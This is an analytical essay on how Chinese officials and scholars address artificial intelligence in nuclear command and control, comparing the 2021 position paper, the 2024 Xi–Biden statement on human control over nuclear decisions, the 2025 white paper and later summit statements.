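# Chinese official and scholarly positions on AI in nuclear command and control

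## How China commands its nuclear forces, and who speaks about AI in them

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, part of a regular count by staff of the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that it now has about 620 warheads (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Like every nuclear-armed state, China has a system of people, sensors, procedures and communication links through which its leaders would detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to the forces. Specialists call this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

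Artificial intelligence (AI) could be used at many points in that system. In November 2024 Xi Jinping, China's leader, and Joe Biden, then US president, affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs restated this position in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), its report to that year's treaty review conference. Chinese officials have said almost nothing in public about AI in the warning, assessment and planning that come before the decision. Chinese officers and academics have written much more about these uses, but their writing carries much less authority.

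### Five jobs, from detection to launch

Nuclear command consists of five tasks, carried out in sequence. The details about China here come from Cunningham (2019), *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, which describes the system using open sources, many of them in Chinese.

1. Detecting a launch. Radars and satellites watch for missiles in flight. A separate network, which the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) began to build in 1974, registers nuclear explosions on Chinese territory. AI could pick a missile's track out of noisy data sooner than an operator would.
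2. Judging whether the attack is real. Officers compare the sensors with one another and with what they know of the political situation. AI could cross-check many sources at once and estimate the odds of a false alarm, and it could also be confidently wrong.
3. Preparing targets and options. Staff officers keep target data current, match missiles to targets and draw up the choices that leaders would see. AI could update the data and rank the plans.
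4. Deciding. The leadership orders a strike or holds back. AI could summarise the situation and recommend a course or, at the extreme, replace the decision.
5. Sending and carrying out the order. The order travels by radio, cable, optical fibre or satellite, and officers can carry it to a missile unit by hand if the links fail. AI could route messages around jammed links and steer the missile in flight.

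*Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) includes a partial translation of a Chinese technical paper that lists three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: to analyse intelligence and assist decisions, to improve command and control systems, and to build launchers with more autonomy. Only the launcher proposal obviously involves the act of firing. Discussing the Xi–Biden statement, analysts at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, likewise argue that a state can keep people in the decision and still use AI in everything from early-warning data to targeting.

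Automation in China's missile force long predates the current AI debate. After 1973 the military leadership told the force to develop an automated command system. In October 1985 the force tested a microcomputer that could handle Chinese characters and relay a commander's instructions during a missile launch, and by about 1998 all its units had the command network. The network transmits orders, merges intelligence, and lets a distant commander watch launch preparations by live video. Chinese texts also use the word "automation" freely. The missile force's 2012 encyclopedia gives "command automation system" as another name for an ordinary command and communications system, so a Chinese reference to automated nuclear command is not evidence of AI.

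### Who can order a launch

Launch authority, the right to order the use of nuclear weapons, belongs to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces and is chaired by Xi. The government's latest arms control white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), describes nuclear command as "highly centralized" and bound to the CMC's orders. The Foreign Ministry's 2026 report has almost the same sentence and adds that the forces keep a "moderate level of alert" in normal times, that the CMC raises the alert under a nuclear threat, and that the forces strike back after a nuclear attack. Neither passage mentions AI. The ministry's report discusses AI twenty paragraphs later, under confidence-building with other countries.

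Cunningham, citing a 2015 Chinese military book, writes that the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, must also authorise both putting nuclear weapons on alert and using them. The official passages don't mention this committee, which Xi also heads.

The CMC had seven members before a long purge of the high command. After the Defence Ministry announced investigations of two more generals in January 2026, CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* counted only one general, Zhang Shengmin, left beside Xi. The two under investigation formally lost their seats in late August, according to Reuters' *China removes two top generals* (2026). In October the Party promoted Zhang to the Politburo, as ABC News reported in *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). By autumn 2026, the "centralized" command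 described in the white paper therefore rested with a commission of two. It is not publicly known how many members must agree to a launch, or who would decide if Xi were dead or out of reach. Cunningham found no open source on the legal framework of Chinese NC3.

From the CMC, an order probably goes to its Joint Operations Command Center in Beijing, then to the headquarters of the PLA Rocket Force, the service that operates land-based missiles. From there it would pass to one of six missile bases and down through brigade and battalion to a launch company. The network also has a "skip-echelon" function that lets Rocket Force headquarters send the order straight to a brigade, battalion or company, which would be important if an attack had destroyed the base in between. According to a 2024 report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, which Saalman (2026) draws on in *AI in Chinese,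 Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, command in a nuclear campaign would most likely run directly from the CMC to the launch units. The two accounts differ over how much the Rocket Force's headquarters would do, but in both, the joint commands that would run a conventional war have no say over nuclear missiles.

This arrangement goes back to 1967, when the CMC issued regulations that put the missile force's development, deployment and operations under its direct control. Specialists distinguish negative control, which prevents unauthorised launches, from positive control, which ensures that authorised ones happen. Every nuclear state wants both, but strengthening one tends to weaken the other. Cunningham reads the Chinese record as showing that leaders have put negative control first whenever they had to choose.

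Cunningham's best evidence is how China stores its warheads. In peacetime it keeps nearly all of them apart from the missiles, many in a depot under the Qinling mountains in Shaanxi province, and they leave the depot only when the leadership raises the alert. The leadership has kept this practice even though it makes the force easier to disarm in a surprise attack, and even though China probably also has technical locks on its weapons, which would make the separation redundant as a safeguard. Cunningham also found no evidence that leaders have delegated launch authority in advance to officers who might survive them. Niu (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*, reports a similar judgment by the Chinese nuclear strategist Wu Riqiang, that China's nuclear command, control and communications system is meant more to prevent mistaken launches than to guarantee ordered ones.

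China's leaders are so reluctant to hand warheads to their own officers that they would plausibly be at least as reluctant to hand a decision to software. That reluctance is a much weaker guide to whether they would use AI for the other four jobs. The automated network of the 1990s served central control by letting Beijing see and reach units several levels down, and AI that did more of this would fit the leaders' preference for central control.

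The navy commands China's missile submarines, and open sources contain little about their communications or about who handles their warheads. An officer cannot hand-deliver written orders to a submarine on patrol. Cunningham notes that this may push leaders to consider delegating authority in advance, which they seem to have avoided on land. Some US officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that the submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed it.

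### No first use, second strike and the size of the force

Since 1964 China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, "at any time and under any circumstances" in the official wording. Because of this no-first-use pledge, the command system must enable Chinese leaders to establish that a nuclear attack has happened or is under way, and must still be able to transmit their order after an attack.

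A second strike is retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. If an enemy expects one, it has little to gain from attacking first, and the defender has less reason to fire in haste. China hides launchers in tunnels across large mountain areas, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that no adversary could be sure of destroying them all. Surviving launchers would still need an order to fire, so the missile force also has reserve and rear command posts, which it staffs once the alert level rises.

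American AI could also affect China's second-strike capability. In a 2018 report summarised by Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University warned that AI-enabled reconnaissance could help the United States find and track mobile launchers. They argued that making Chinese retaliation less credible would be enough to unsettle both sides, even if China could still retaliate. Much Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons reflects this worry and discusses American sensors far more than Chinese command posts.

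Chinese strategists disagree on whether China's no-first-use pledge would permit a launch after detecting incoming missiles but before they land. According to Kristensen and colleagues, officials have also said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Party's hold on power. Kristensen and colleagues, however, see little evidence that the government has departed from the policy. China's warhead storage also fits the pledge, since a force that must first fetch its warheads from a depot is poorly prepared for a surprise attack. That argument gets weaker if China keeps more missiles armed.

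China has built about 350 new missile silos in recent years, 320 of them in three desert fields, and the Pentagon reported in 2025 that more than 100 of these probably held missiles. The Rocket Force has about 775 launchers for missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, though far from all have warheads assigned. Of these launchers, 475 are for missiles that can reach the continental United States. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024 and expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Chinese government says it keeps its forces at the "minimum level" that national security requires, but it has never defined that level.

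### How much of this is reconstruction

China has never disclosed how many nuclear warheads it has. Kristensen and colleagues work from satellite images, parades, government statements and private conversations with officials, and they cannot reproduce the Pentagon's total unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They have found no widespread loading of missiles there in commercial imagery. The estimate of 620 warheads therefore rests partly on trust in American intelligence, which has been badly wrong about China before. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's count in 2020 was in the low 200s.

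The command system is even harder to study, because satellite images can't show procedures as they do silos. Cunningham relied on textbooks for PLA officers, histories by retired insiders and military newspapers, and her account of the backup communications relies on a missile force textbook from 2004. Outside accounts also differ on the number of alert levels. She describes three, while Kristensen and colleagues give a six-stage sequence pieced together by other outside analysts. Forecasts also go out of date. In 2019 Cunningham thought a working Chinese system of early-warning satellites was about a decade away, but by early 2025 China probably had five such satellites in orbit, according to the Pentagon.

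Outside accounts also borrow from one another. Kristensen and colleagues warn that governments and think tanks build on each other's estimates, sometimes without the reader noticing, and so create an echo chamber. Claims about AI need particular care here. Saalman writes that AI would "ostensibly" help the Rocket Force sift warning data, which is an expectation about a sensible use, not a report of an installed system. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists the extent of AI integration in nuclear command generally as an area of growing uncertainty.

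### Which Chinese sources carry weight

A Chinese text on AI and nuclear weapons may come from the head of state or from a lecturer at a maritime university. The ranking here roughly reflects how close the people who approved each text are to those who would order the use of nuclear weapons.

| Rank | Source | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaders' statements and government white papers | China's public commitments |
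| 2 | Foreign Ministry papers and statements at the United Nations | How diplomats word those commitments for a given forum |
| 3 | PLA textbooks | What officers learn about nuclear operations |
| 4 | *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper | What the military allows its own readers to hear |
| 5 | Authors at PLA academies and universities | What military researchers study and worry about |
| 6 | Scholars at universities and policy institutes | What experts may debate in public and tell foreigners |

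The most authoritative texts are also the vaguest. Officials repeat approved sentences from one document to the next, and the passage on improving "strategic early warning, command and control" appears in nearly identical words in the 2025 white paper and the 2026 treaty report. Such repetition is good evidence that a sentence is policy, but it does not clarify what the sentence covers. Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* similarly criticizes the white paper as a whole for neither openly acknowledging the nuclear build-up nor explaining its logic. According to Saalman, China's 2017 national AI plan has only one nuclear reference, which concerns the security of nuclear power plants.

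Textbooks are more detailed but less authoritative. The best known is *The Science of Military Strategy*, published in separate editions by the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, and by National Defense University, which trains its senior officers. These books show how the PLA teaches its officers to think. The regulations that would govern a launch are secret, and Saalman found few concrete details on NC3 even in the 2020 edition.

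In less authoritative texts, the author matters as much as the outlet. A signed column in *PLA Daily* gives one person's view, which an editor was willing to print. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* includes two contrasting examples. In 2021 an expert wrote in *PLA Daily* that the nuclear false alarms of 1980 and 1983 were a reason not to build automated retaliation systems. In 2025 a National Defense University text praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Read alone, the column would suggest that the PLA is cautious and the tribute that it is in a hurry, but neither text settles policy.

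Authors at the Academy of Military Science, National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology (the PLA's science and engineering school) are military personnel or work for them. Some may know how the real command system works, but those who do cannot describe it. The civilian scholars work at institutions such as Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the Foreign Ministry's China Institute of International Studies (CIIS), the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), and Peking and Fudan universities. CISS is also the main Chinese host of track-two dialogues on military AI, which are unofficial talks between experts from two countries. Scholars who take part may brief officials afterwards, which gives their views some indirect weight, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether officials took those views into account.

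Niu, who writes from Tsinghua, gives an example of what academic debate can reveal. In the early 2000s Chinese scholars argued openly over how to answer American missile defence. Shi Yinhong, a prominent scholar of international relations, urged China against a massive build-up, and others attacked his position in print. As relations with Washington collapsed towards 2020, the argument stopped, and only calls for a larger force could still be heard. The journals reflected this change in what people could say, but they contained no announcement of the new silos, which the outside world learned of from satellite images in 2021.

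A lack of Chinese scholarship on a subject can also mislead. Niu points to the general lack of Chinese academic research on tactical nuclear weapons as a sign that China regards all nuclear weapons as strategic. Yet the Pentagon reported in 2025 that China was probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons. If the Pentagon is right, the lack of research was a poor guide to the weapons programme, and the lack of scholarly writing on AI inside Chinese NC3 would be an equally poor guide to engineers' work there.

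Chinese scholars very often write about the United States. Saalman finds American systems prominent in papers from many Chinese institutions, civilian and military, and describes the academic analyses as informed by Western writing. Su and Yuan cite two PLA analysts whose discussion of AI in the nuclear field follows a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. One reason for this focus is that American official documents on nuclear command are plentiful and public, while the Chinese equivalents are secret. Another is that the United States is the adversary whose systems Chinese planners most need to understand. An author who wants to raise a risk that also applies at home can do so more safely with an American case, though outsiders can rarely show that a given author had this in mind.

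A claim in a Chinese journal that AI will speed up the recognition of a nuclear attack may therefore be a forecast about China, a description of an American programme or a paraphrase of an English-language article. Translated excerpts often omit the context needed to tell which. Saalman also cautions that borrowed ideas can still shape Chinese research, whether Chinese engineers set out to counter an American capability or to build their own.

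## What the Chinese government has said about human control

Most of what the Chinese government has said about human control and nuclear weapons is in two statements. In 2021, it said that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control. In November 2024, it addressed only the decision to use nuclear weapons, saying that people must keep control over it. Chinese officials have since repeated both statements. The government did not define "human control" in either one, and as Saalman points out, it remains unclear what China means by the term.

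### "Relevant weapon systems"

The older sentence appears in a position paper on military uses of AI that Li Song, then China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted in Geneva in December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This UN treaty restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but does not cover nuclear weapons. According to Xinhua (2021), the Chinese state news agency, Li described the paper as China's first proposal for regulating military uses of AI.

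The English text of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) states, in a paragraph on technological security, that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control". Countries must also try to ensure "human suspension at any time", meaning that people can stop the weapons. The ministry didn't list the relevant systems. It used the phrase "relevant weapon systems" twice more, both times in a paragraph on law and ethics, alongside demands that countries reduce collateral casualties and prevent indiscriminate effects. These concerns apply to drones and other autonomous weapons on a battlefield. China (2022) used the same phrase in a July paper on lethal autonomous weapons, again in connection with the laws of war.

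The 2021 paper does not use the word "nuclear", but the ministry was probably thinking partly of nuclear risks. Its first demand, under "strategic security", is that the major powers prevent "strategic miscalculation" and damage to "global strategic balance and stability", which is how Chinese officials usually talk about nuclear relations. It is much less certain that the ministry meant the sentence on human control to apply to nuclear missiles.

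Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch, so a nuclear-armed one could not meet the demand that people be able to stop a weapon at any time. Either the drafters weren't thinking of nuclear missiles, or they meant that people must be able to stop the process up to the moment of launch. Warning software could easily meet the demand, since an operator can switch it off, but a program that sorts radar data is not obviously a "weapon system".

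Other parts of the paper would matter more to nuclear command if China applied them there. The ministry asked countries to avoid "premature use" of technologies that may cause serious consequences, to keep people interacting with the machine throughout a weapon's life, and to train operators. Avoiding premature use would be hard in early warning, because no country can test its software on a real nuclear attack.

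The paper calls on "countries" in general to do all of this. China can hardly exempt itself, but the paper contains no commitment specific to China and no provisions for reporting or verification. According to Saalman, China told the same forum in 2024 that dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones would require a legal instrument to prohibit the former and measures to reduce the risks of the latter. A system that launched nuclear missiles by itself would be a strong candidate for prohibition, but a treaty on conventional weapons is unlikely to include such a ban.

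The Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Foreign Ministry published in October 2023, added little. Its sentence on military AI, as Saalman quotes it, asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using the technology. The words "prudent" and "responsible" come from the 2021 paper. The sentence does not name any class of weapon or specify who must control what.

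### Geneva, Lima and the nuclear decision

In May 2024, American officials called on China to match the US pledge that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The same month, the two governments held their first talks on AI, in Geneva. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the talks with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese readout, described the result as "very limited consensus" and no agreement.

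China's account of the meeting, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), covers AI risks, global governance and economic development. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans complained about "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure". The dispute over American technology controls evidently took up much of Beijing's attention.

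The Geneva talks probably did not deal with nuclear command. Saalman traces the later sentence on nuclear weapons to them, but VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* reports that they are not believed to have covered the subject. Both may be partly right if the talks opened a channel and officials settled the wording elsewhere. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months beforehand.

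China responded to the American call on 16 November 2024, when Xi met Biden in Lima, with a sentence shared by both governments rather than a declaration of its own. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting, so they can be compared clause by clause.

- The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) has three points on AI. The leaders affirmed the need to address AI's risks and improve its safety. They also affirmed that the two countries must "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The third point is that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".
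- China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), which the ministry posted at 8:28 the next morning, has the nuclear point in the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. It leaves out AI's risks and safety, and the point on military AI as well.
- China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a spokesperson's fuller account posted three and a half hours later, restores both omissions and otherwise matches the American version closely.

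The nuclear clause is the most stable part of the text, appearing even in the short Chinese version, which omits everything else about danger. According to a transcript kept by the American Presidency Project, an American official had told reporters beforehand that the agreement would appear in the readout and that it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement. The wording therefore looks like something the two sides had negotiated rather than a stray remark by a president.

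The clause itself does not mention AI, but it appears in a passage on AI in all three accounts, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) makes the connection explicit with the words "human control, instead of AI". The verb "maintain" also implies that people control the decision now. Neither government offered evidence for that, though it fits what outsiders know of China's centralised command.

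Xi agreed only that people would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Journalists often described this agreement more broadly. GZERO Media, for example, wrote in a headline that China refused "AI-powered nukes".

How much the two Chinese formulas would exclude becomes clearer when they are applied to particular cases.

| Case | Control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | Control over "relevant weapon systems" (2021) |
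|---|---|---|
| Software classifies a radar track as an incoming missile | Permitted, since leaders still decide | Unclear, since a sensor network may not count as a weapon system |
| Software ranks the strike options and recommends one | Permitted, unless leaders have no real chance to refuse | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Leaders approve within minutes a strike based on a warning they cannot check | Permitted by the letter | Permitted by the letter |
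| Missiles launch when sensors register nuclear explosions and no order comes | Forbidden, unless switching the system on counts as the decision | Forbidden, if nuclear missiles are "relevant" |
| A missile launched on a valid order picks its own route | Permitted, since the decision came earlier | Unclear; nobody could suspend it in flight, as the 2021 text asks |

The third row shows the biggest weakness. A leader with a few minutes and a screen of machine-processed data controls the decision in the sense that nothing happens without an order. Any fuller control depends on the quality of the warning and on having the time and means to question it, and the Lima sentence covers none of these. American policy since 2022, by contrast, also keeps a person in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision.

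The fourth row raises the question of when people must exercise control. If leaders activate an automatic system during a crisis and die in the first strike, one could argue that people still controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, because they chose the conditions in advance. "Maintain human control" suggests more continuous control than that, but the Lima text doesn't settle the question.

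The sentence imposes little obligation. It is an unsigned political affirmation with no inspection and no consequence for breaking it, and Biden left office two months later. It does have Xi's personal authority, which places it very high among Chinese texts on military AI. The Foreign Ministry later repeated it in China's own 2026 treaty report, which is closer to what Washington had asked for in May 2024 than a joint affirmation with an American president.

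### The white paper of November 2025

China did not repeat the Lima sentence in its general statements on military AI. In April 2025, five months after Lima, it sent the UN a submission that the General Assembly had invited in a resolution on military AI. In the English text, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to the 2021 paper and the 2023 initiative. It asks countries to regard the human as the "final subject of responsibility" and to ensure that "relevant weapon systems" are under human control. The text does not mention Lima or nuclear weapons. It also omits the earlier demand that people be able to stop a weapon at any time, which was the most concrete thing the ministry had said about what control requires.

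The government published its arms control white paper on 27 November 2025. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls it the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about twenty years. In the English text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the passage on military AI says that "human primacy must be upheld" and that people must bear the final responsibility. It calls for "all relevant weapons systems" to be kept under human control so that none of them acts without authorisation. It also describes people, not weapons, as the "decisive element" in war, which echoes a line Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 and reflects Party doctrine more than launch procedures.

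Unlike the 2021 paper, the white paper also addresses China's own conduct. It says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" but, in the same sentence, that China "advances its military intelligence" in line with worldwide military trends and its own defence needs. "Military intelligence" here almost certainly means building forces around AI, which the PLA calls intelligentization, rather than spying. The white paper then stresses the need for quality control and a way of responding to risks, but does not say whether either would extend to the nuclear forces.

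Saalman describes the passage as a return to a broader formula after the explicitly nuclear one of 2024, and takes it as a sign that China's posture is "subject to ambiguity and change". The best evidence for reading this as a retreat from the Lima pledge is in another chapter of the white paper, on nuclear weapons. That chapter lists China's past declarations at length but omits the pledge, in which Xi and Biden agreed on human control over nuclear use. The list includes the 1998 declaration in which China and the United States said they would not target each other, the 2022 joint statement of the five recognised nuclear powers, and even China's advance notice of a missile test in September 2024, two months before the pledge.

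The same document attacks the American Golden Dome missile defence programme and reports that a monitoring station in Kunming received its certification in August 2025, so an old draft is unlikely to explain why Lima is missing. Whoever updated the text either didn't think of Lima or chose not to mention it.

The alternative is that the wider formula already includes the nuclear one, and the government was simply repeating what it had said about military AI since 2021. The April submission supports this reading because it shows that the phrase "relevant weapon systems" had been in use all along, so the government did not return to it in November. The white paper's layout also supports this reading. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, its chapter on "emerging fields", which covers AI, space and cyberspace, is new compared with the white papers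 of 1995 and 2005. Nuclear weapons have their own part in a different chapter. On the day the white paper came out, China (2025) also submitted a paper on autonomous weapons to the convention on conventional weapons, citing the 2021 position paper. The people who write on military AI and those who write on nuclear policy seem to work from different sets of texts.

The two passages also overlap in substance. The AI passage calls for control in order "to prevent unauthorized actions". The nuclear passage claims that strict laws and "reliable technical means" prevent "unauthorized or accidental launch". A nuclear missile that software could launch by itself would conflict with both passages. Saalman notes that the United States speaks of "human control" for nuclear decisions but only of "human judgement" for conventional weapons. China uses "human control" for both kinds of weapons, so it is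 more natural to read its general formula as covering both.

The main evidence against the retreat reading is that China repeated the Lima position in 2026 to the members of the main nuclear treaty. A government that wanted to drop the position would not have done that. The second reading also goes further than the evidence. "Relevant" may not include nuclear missiles, and even if it does, the sentence is about weapon systems rather than the decision to use them. China uses both formulas, but only the Lima one names nuclear weapons, so it is the one to cite when holding Beijing to a nuclear commitment.

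It is unclear why the white paper omits the pledge. One possible reason is that the pledge was a risk-reduction measure requested by Washington, and the white paper is critical of such measures. It says that none can be "universally applied" because the nuclear powers differ so much, and it describes creating crises while calling for risk reduction as "hypocritical". It favors having other states give up the first use of nuclear weapons instead.

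### The Chinese wording

Where Chinese and English versions are both available, they mostly agree. The English version of China's April 2025 submission says that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control". The Chinese version, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, says 确保由人控制相关武器系统, literally "ensure that people control the relevant weapon systems". The meaning is much the same, though the Chinese is, if anything, a little more direct because it makes people the subject of "control".

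The adjective 相关 ("relevant") is very common in Chinese official prose and often means little more than "in question", whereas the English word suggests a legal category with undisclosed contents. The weapons in question would then be those the document covers, namely weapons that use AI. On that reading, a nuclear missile is "relevant" if, and only if, AI forms part of it. This usage doesn't establish what the drafters intended, but it makes a deliberate loophole somewhat less likely than the English suggests.

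The English and Chinese versions of a Defence Ministry statement differ more clearly. On 11 March 2026 the ministry's spokesman Jiang Bin, a senior colonel, was asked about reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. The ministry's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (roughly, "military uses of AI should be led by people and kept from running out of control") gives his answer in both languages. In the English, Jiang says that human primacy must be upheld and that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese includes only the first point, 人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导 ("military applications of AI should continue to be led by people").

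Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) then gave foreign readers the longer version. A translator may have supplied the missing sentence as a standard line, and China had put it in its own Chinese text the year before, so there is no reason to suspect a trick. But small differences in the English are therefore weak evidence, including the word "all" in the white paper's "all relevant weapons systems", which makes the phrase look stronger than the "relevant weapon systems" of 2021.

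"Human primacy", which Saalman identifies as a new term in the white paper's official English, also sounds grander than the Chinese. The verb in Jiang's statement, 主导, means to lead or to play the dominant part. A commander can lead a process while leaving many of its steps to other people or to machines. The ministry left the stricter word, 控制 ("control"), out of its Chinese answer that day.

Jiang criticized the United States in more detail than he described China's own position. The dangers he named included letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" (过度影响战争决策) and giving algorithms power over life and death. The first covers advice and assessment as well as the act of firing, so it is more relevant to the early stages of nuclear command than the Lima sentence is. By objecting only to excessive influence, Jiang accepted that AI will influence decisions about war, and he did not indicate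 how much influence would be excessive. Because he was talking about the United States, Beijing has set this standard for an adversary but has not yet publicly applied it to its own command posts.

### The military AI summits

Outside the UN, international summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, have produced declarations that governments may endorse. Saalman counts 58 states that signed the 2023 Call to Action, which covers safeguards and human oversight, and 63 that endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action, which emphasises human control over the use of nuclear weapons. She lists China as having endorsed neither, but press reports in 2023 named China among the governments behind the Call to Action. China's refusal to endorse the 2024 Blueprint is not in dispute, and it again withheld its endorsement at the third summit in February 2026.

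China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint was probably not a rejection of human control over nuclear weapons. Governments presented the Blueprint on 11 September 2024, and on 16 November Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons with the United States in Lima. Beijing would have been unlikely to do so if it objected to the principle.

The forum is a more likely obstacle. The white paper says the UN should play the central part in setting rules for new technologies, and it rejects "discriminatory and exclusive rules" made by blocs of countries. Saalman observes that Western governments have driven the REAIM process, even where South Korea was co-host. By staying out, China avoids endorsing a text that others wrote and keeps its nuclear commitment to the wording Xi approved.

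In its November 2025 paper, China called the convention on conventional weapons the "most appropriate" place to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that those discussions had spread from Geneva to New York during that year. Nuclear command will rarely come up in talks on autonomous weapons as long as those talks stay within a treaty on conventional arms. Keeping its nuclear forces out of the discussion is convenient for China, but it may prefer the convention for other reasons, such as the convention's habit of deciding by consensus.

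### Three summits in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports Guo's reasoning that the two leading AI powers should promote the technology's development and improve its governance. Guo's remarks in that report do not mention nuclear weapons or military AI. The agreement was a step back to the form of the Geneva talks, because the two governments agreed to talk but did not agree on any principle.

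*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after another summit in September. The channel could matter more for nuclear command than any of the statements on human control. If an AI system on one side produced a false warning or did something alarming near the other side's forces, a message explaining it within minutes might keep leaders from assuming hostile intent. That would depend on whether the channel reaches military commanders and whether the two governments count a fault in a warning system as an "AI incident". It would also require a government that keeps its command system secret to admit during a crisis that part of it had failed.

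Xi and Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the two sides gave different accounts of the talks. Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" but did not say what they were. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported Bessent's remark that month but found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

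The Chinese phrase has the widest scope of any so far. The 2021 sentence was about weapons and the 2024 one was about a decision, while this one is about all AI, civilian or military. Read literally, it would cover the software in a warning centre. But it is too general to guide an officer's actions, and it doesn't mention nuclear weapons. It also came from a meeting about AI in general, so it could just as well express a fear that AI systems will escape their makers' control.

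Bessent's version is narrower in subject and far more useful. "Military decisions" include judging whether an attack is real and choosing which targets to put before the leadership, so the principle would cover the parts of nuclear command that the Lima sentence does not. It is also weaker, since a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer confirms what the software has concluded. So far, the only source for this version is one American official, and Beijing has not put it in writing.

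## How Chinese scholars define human control and where they would draw the line

The Chinese government has never defined "human control", but a group of Chinese academics and retired officers has tried to, through unofficial talks with Americans on military AI. Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run the talks since October 2019. The group's definitions do not deal with nuclear command, but members have written about it separately. Sun Chenghao, the most specific of them, accepts that AI will be part of nuclear command and wants the Chinese and US governments to agree on limits.

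### The talks between CISS and Brookings

Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, traced the talks to a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, where Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister. She was speaking at the two institutions' January 2025 webinar, transcribed by Brookings as *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks on the American side, said the organisers feared an arms race between two countries with little trust and few channels of communication. They hoped that norms agreed by the two powers would spread to others, as had happened with nuclear non-proliferation. The Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian businessman, funds the talks. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026.

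The Chinese team is based at a university but has military ties. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 members by name, including the nuclear strategist Wu Riqiang and two retired senior colonels from National Defense University, followed by "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Two professors from the National University of Defense Technology also worked on the definitions. Colin Kahl, who headed the American delegation, ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden.

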